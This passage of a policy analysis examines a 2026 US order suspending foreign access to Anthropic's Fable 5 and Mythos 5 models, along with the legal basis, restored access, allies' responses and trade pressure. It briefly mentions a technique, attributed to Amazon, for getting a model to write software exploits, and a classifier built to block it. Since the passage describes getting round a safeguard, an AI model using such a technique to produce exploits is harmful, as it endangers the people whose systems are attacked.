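Anthropic obeyed but objected that the letter did not explain the security concern, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no developer could release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

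Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. They were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
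- **30 June:** The Department lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 came back for users worldwide.
- **By 14 July:** Anthropic had begun to offer Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, in coordination with the government.

Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. The United States therefore got a safeguard changed for users everywhere in under three weeks, while Italy had needed about a month to get smaller changes from OpenAI, mostly confined to Europe.

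### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

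Both grounds were weak. The Department had never treated access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to give the Department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The Department had also turned a rule about spies in a few countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

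An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Department had exceeded its authority. Even if the customer is right, the lawsuit gives other countries little protection, because the letter took effect immediately and a lawsuit can take years.

### Who decides on access now

The American government has since relied mostly on requests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, calling this a short-term step. A voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release followed, but it covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). In August, officials told companies that the government would not publish the scheme's framework, according to Semafor's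 *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

New partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's most restricted models also need US government approval, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but the article's sources dispute that. A foreign bank that wants such a model therefore has to satisfy American officials as well as the developer, and it cannot read the rules those officials apply.

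The rules for chips are public and formal. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This includes Hong Kong companies, which will find it harder to rent computing power abroad. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Singapore has therefore lost part of its advantage over Hong Kong in getting chips.

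### British banks and British testers

British banks had trouble getting Mythos even before the June order. In late May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said they still had no access six weeks after the model first caused concern. Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but the request seemed to be held up in a process with the American administration, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

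By mid-July only a few banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the local operations of American lenders. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the head of one of Britain's largest banks said big British lenders still had no date for getting it. JPMorgan was in the first group to receive Mythos in April, so it had a three-month head start in finding flaws in its own systems.

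Bailey asked for international coordination in May, in his Mansion House speech in July and in his August letter to the G20, and in September he called for rigorous testing of frontier models (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). No public evidence suggests that his appeals got British banks access to the model any sooner.

Britain did better on access for testing. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model,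 but that is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain had something useful to offer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But the Americans may only have wanted to test the models first, in which case they gave up little. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said in the same article that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on developers volunteering their models.

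### What other allies did

Politicians in several countries called the June order a wake-up call. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes two members of the European Parliament, one accusing the United States of holding a "kill-switch" and the other warning of "digital colonization". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this".

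Not everyone in Britain objected to the restrictions on Mythos. Darktrace, a Cambridge cybersecurity company, saw them as a safety measure rather than an attempt to shut Britain out, according to Koopman (2026), in *Darktrace*.

Governments did less than they said, but a few things did change:

- **France** announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, and cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason.
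- **Britain** published a plan for AI in financial services in July and named four American cloud companies as critical suppliers to the sector. One of the Treasury's advisers suggested adding AI developers.
- **The EU's** cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, though it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

Britain's regulators had warned banks about relying on a few technology suppliers long before June, so the order may only have sped up the designations. There is no public record of an ally responding to the order with a tariff, a ban or a limit on supplies to American developers.

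Alex Stamos, a security executive, said American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. If a bank lost $1 million for every day without a model, a backup that could do 80% of the work would save it $15.2 million in a nineteen-day cut-off (0.8 × 19 × $1 million). If the backup costs $3 million a year, it is worth buying when the chance of such a cut-off is above about 20% a year.

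Such a backup works for routine tasks, but a bank that wants Mythos for its unusual skill at finding software flaws has no equivalent to switch to. Open-weight models are months behind in cyber skills, and when one catches up, criminals can download it as soon as the bank can.

### American trade threats over technology rules

Losing access to a model is a new danger, but the United States has threatened trade penalties over foreign technology rules for years. The table shows how seven jurisdictions had responded by the end of 2025.

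| Jurisdiction | Rule | American pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% tax on large digital companies | Threat in 2019 of tariffs up to 100% on $2.4 billion of goods | Paused the tax in 2020, then resumed it |
| Canada | 3% tax on large digital companies | Donald Trump ended trade talks in June 2025 | Dropped the tax two days later |
| India | 6% levy on online advertising | Tariffs expected in April 2025 | Abolished the levy |
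| Malaysia | Plan for platforms to pay 6% of local revenue into a fund | Tariffs in 2025 | Promised to exempt American companies |
| Britain | 2% tax on large digital companies | Tariffs, and a suspended technology deal | Kept the tax |
| Brazil | Court orders against social media companies | 50% tariff on many goods from August 2025 | Kept the orders and passed a law on children's safety online |
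| EU | Laws on online platforms and digital markets | Threats of tariffs and visa bans on individuals | Kept the laws and fined Google and X |

Three of the seven gave way, each dropping a charge on revenue, but the British and French taxes survived. The EU kept its existing laws but promised in August 2025 not to adopt network fees, which would have made large technology companies pay for the internet traffic they generate.

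Countries that gave way to the US later came under pressure again. The US tariff on Indian goods reached 50% in August 2025, partly because India bought Russian oil. Trump ended talks with Canada again in October, this time over a television advertisement. Brazil refused to back down, and in November Trump removed most of the extra tariff on its coffee and beef because Americans were complaining about food prices.

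None of these rules was about frontier AI. The closest case is the EU's AI Act. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems after the American government pushed for weaker rules, but many European companies also wanted them weakened and the technical standards were late, so it is hard to say how much American pressure mattered. The Act's rules for frontier developers became enforceable on schedule, seven weeks after the Fable order.

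Europe also has its own companies to protect. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible target.

China also retaliates. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple but essential chips that cost a few cents each. The Netherlands gave way and suspended its order in November, despite having ASML's monopoly as leverage.

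### Three readings of the June order

Sceptics see the order as proof that dependent countries cannot bargain. They would expect allies to complain without retaliating, access to return when the United States decides, and foreigners to regain it last. All of this happened with Mythos. Their view fits less well with the EU enforcing its rules on schedule or Britain regaining its testing access. But Britain's case is only a small exception, because it asked for a favour it could not have insisted on.

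Advocates of joint pressure see the shock as a reason for middle powers to combine, and would expect it to lead to shared purchasing, common conditions for developers or a threat to withhold chip-making supplies. So far it has led mostly to speeches. Emmanuel Macron, France's president, proposed working with India on AI, and Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, promised to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. Meanwhile, Britain and the EU each negotiated their own access to the models. A side deal like these can break a coalition, as in the earlier example, although here no coalition had formed. Britain's G20 presidency will be a better test of whether the shock leads middle powers to act together.

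The third reading is that the cut-off also hurt the United States, so its customers have some leverage. If so, we would expect American companies to lobby for access to return, buyers to look elsewhere, and the government to hesitate before cutting off access again. The heads of Nvidia, Adobe and other American technology companies did lobby for the models' return. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public that month, and one venture capitalist told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) also found Chinese models in several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The Chinese models may have been rising in the rankings anyway because they are cheap.

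This reading best explains why the ban ended quickly, but the leverage was partly accidental. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American customers also lost Fable and had their own reason to complain. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreigners would have lost access, and the pressure on the government would have been weaker. Developers and their customers now have a reason to build such checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out which users are foreign nationals and which tools call the restricted models. These precautions would make the next ban less disruptive for Americans, and therefore easier to impose.

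The government has also moved from recalling models to approving partners in advance. This may be because foreigners are less angry about never receiving a model than about losing one, and no customer has to rewrite its software.

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as another punishment that had little to do with foreigners. The similar request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But even if those observers are right, countries that rely on American models could lose access to them over a dispute they have no part in.

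### What Hong Kong has to lose

The June order made little difference to Hong Kong because Anthropic already excluded the city. Hong Kong businesses would lose more if Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from publishing new open-weight models.

Hong Kong is much more exposed through its banks, which need access to US dollars. A 2020 American law lets the United States sanction banks that do significant business with Hong Kong officials it has sanctioned. Banks reacted quickly. In November 2020, Carrie Lam, then the city's leader, said the government was paying her salary in cash because she had no bank account.

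A Hong Kong rule that seriously hurt American developers would therefore be risky, but the city has little reason to write one, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there directly. A rule requiring AI companies listed in Hong Kong to publish their safety tests would currently apply to Chinese developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax. The United States would have no obvious reason to punish the city for that, so Hong Kong's government would mainly need to worry about Beijing's reaction.
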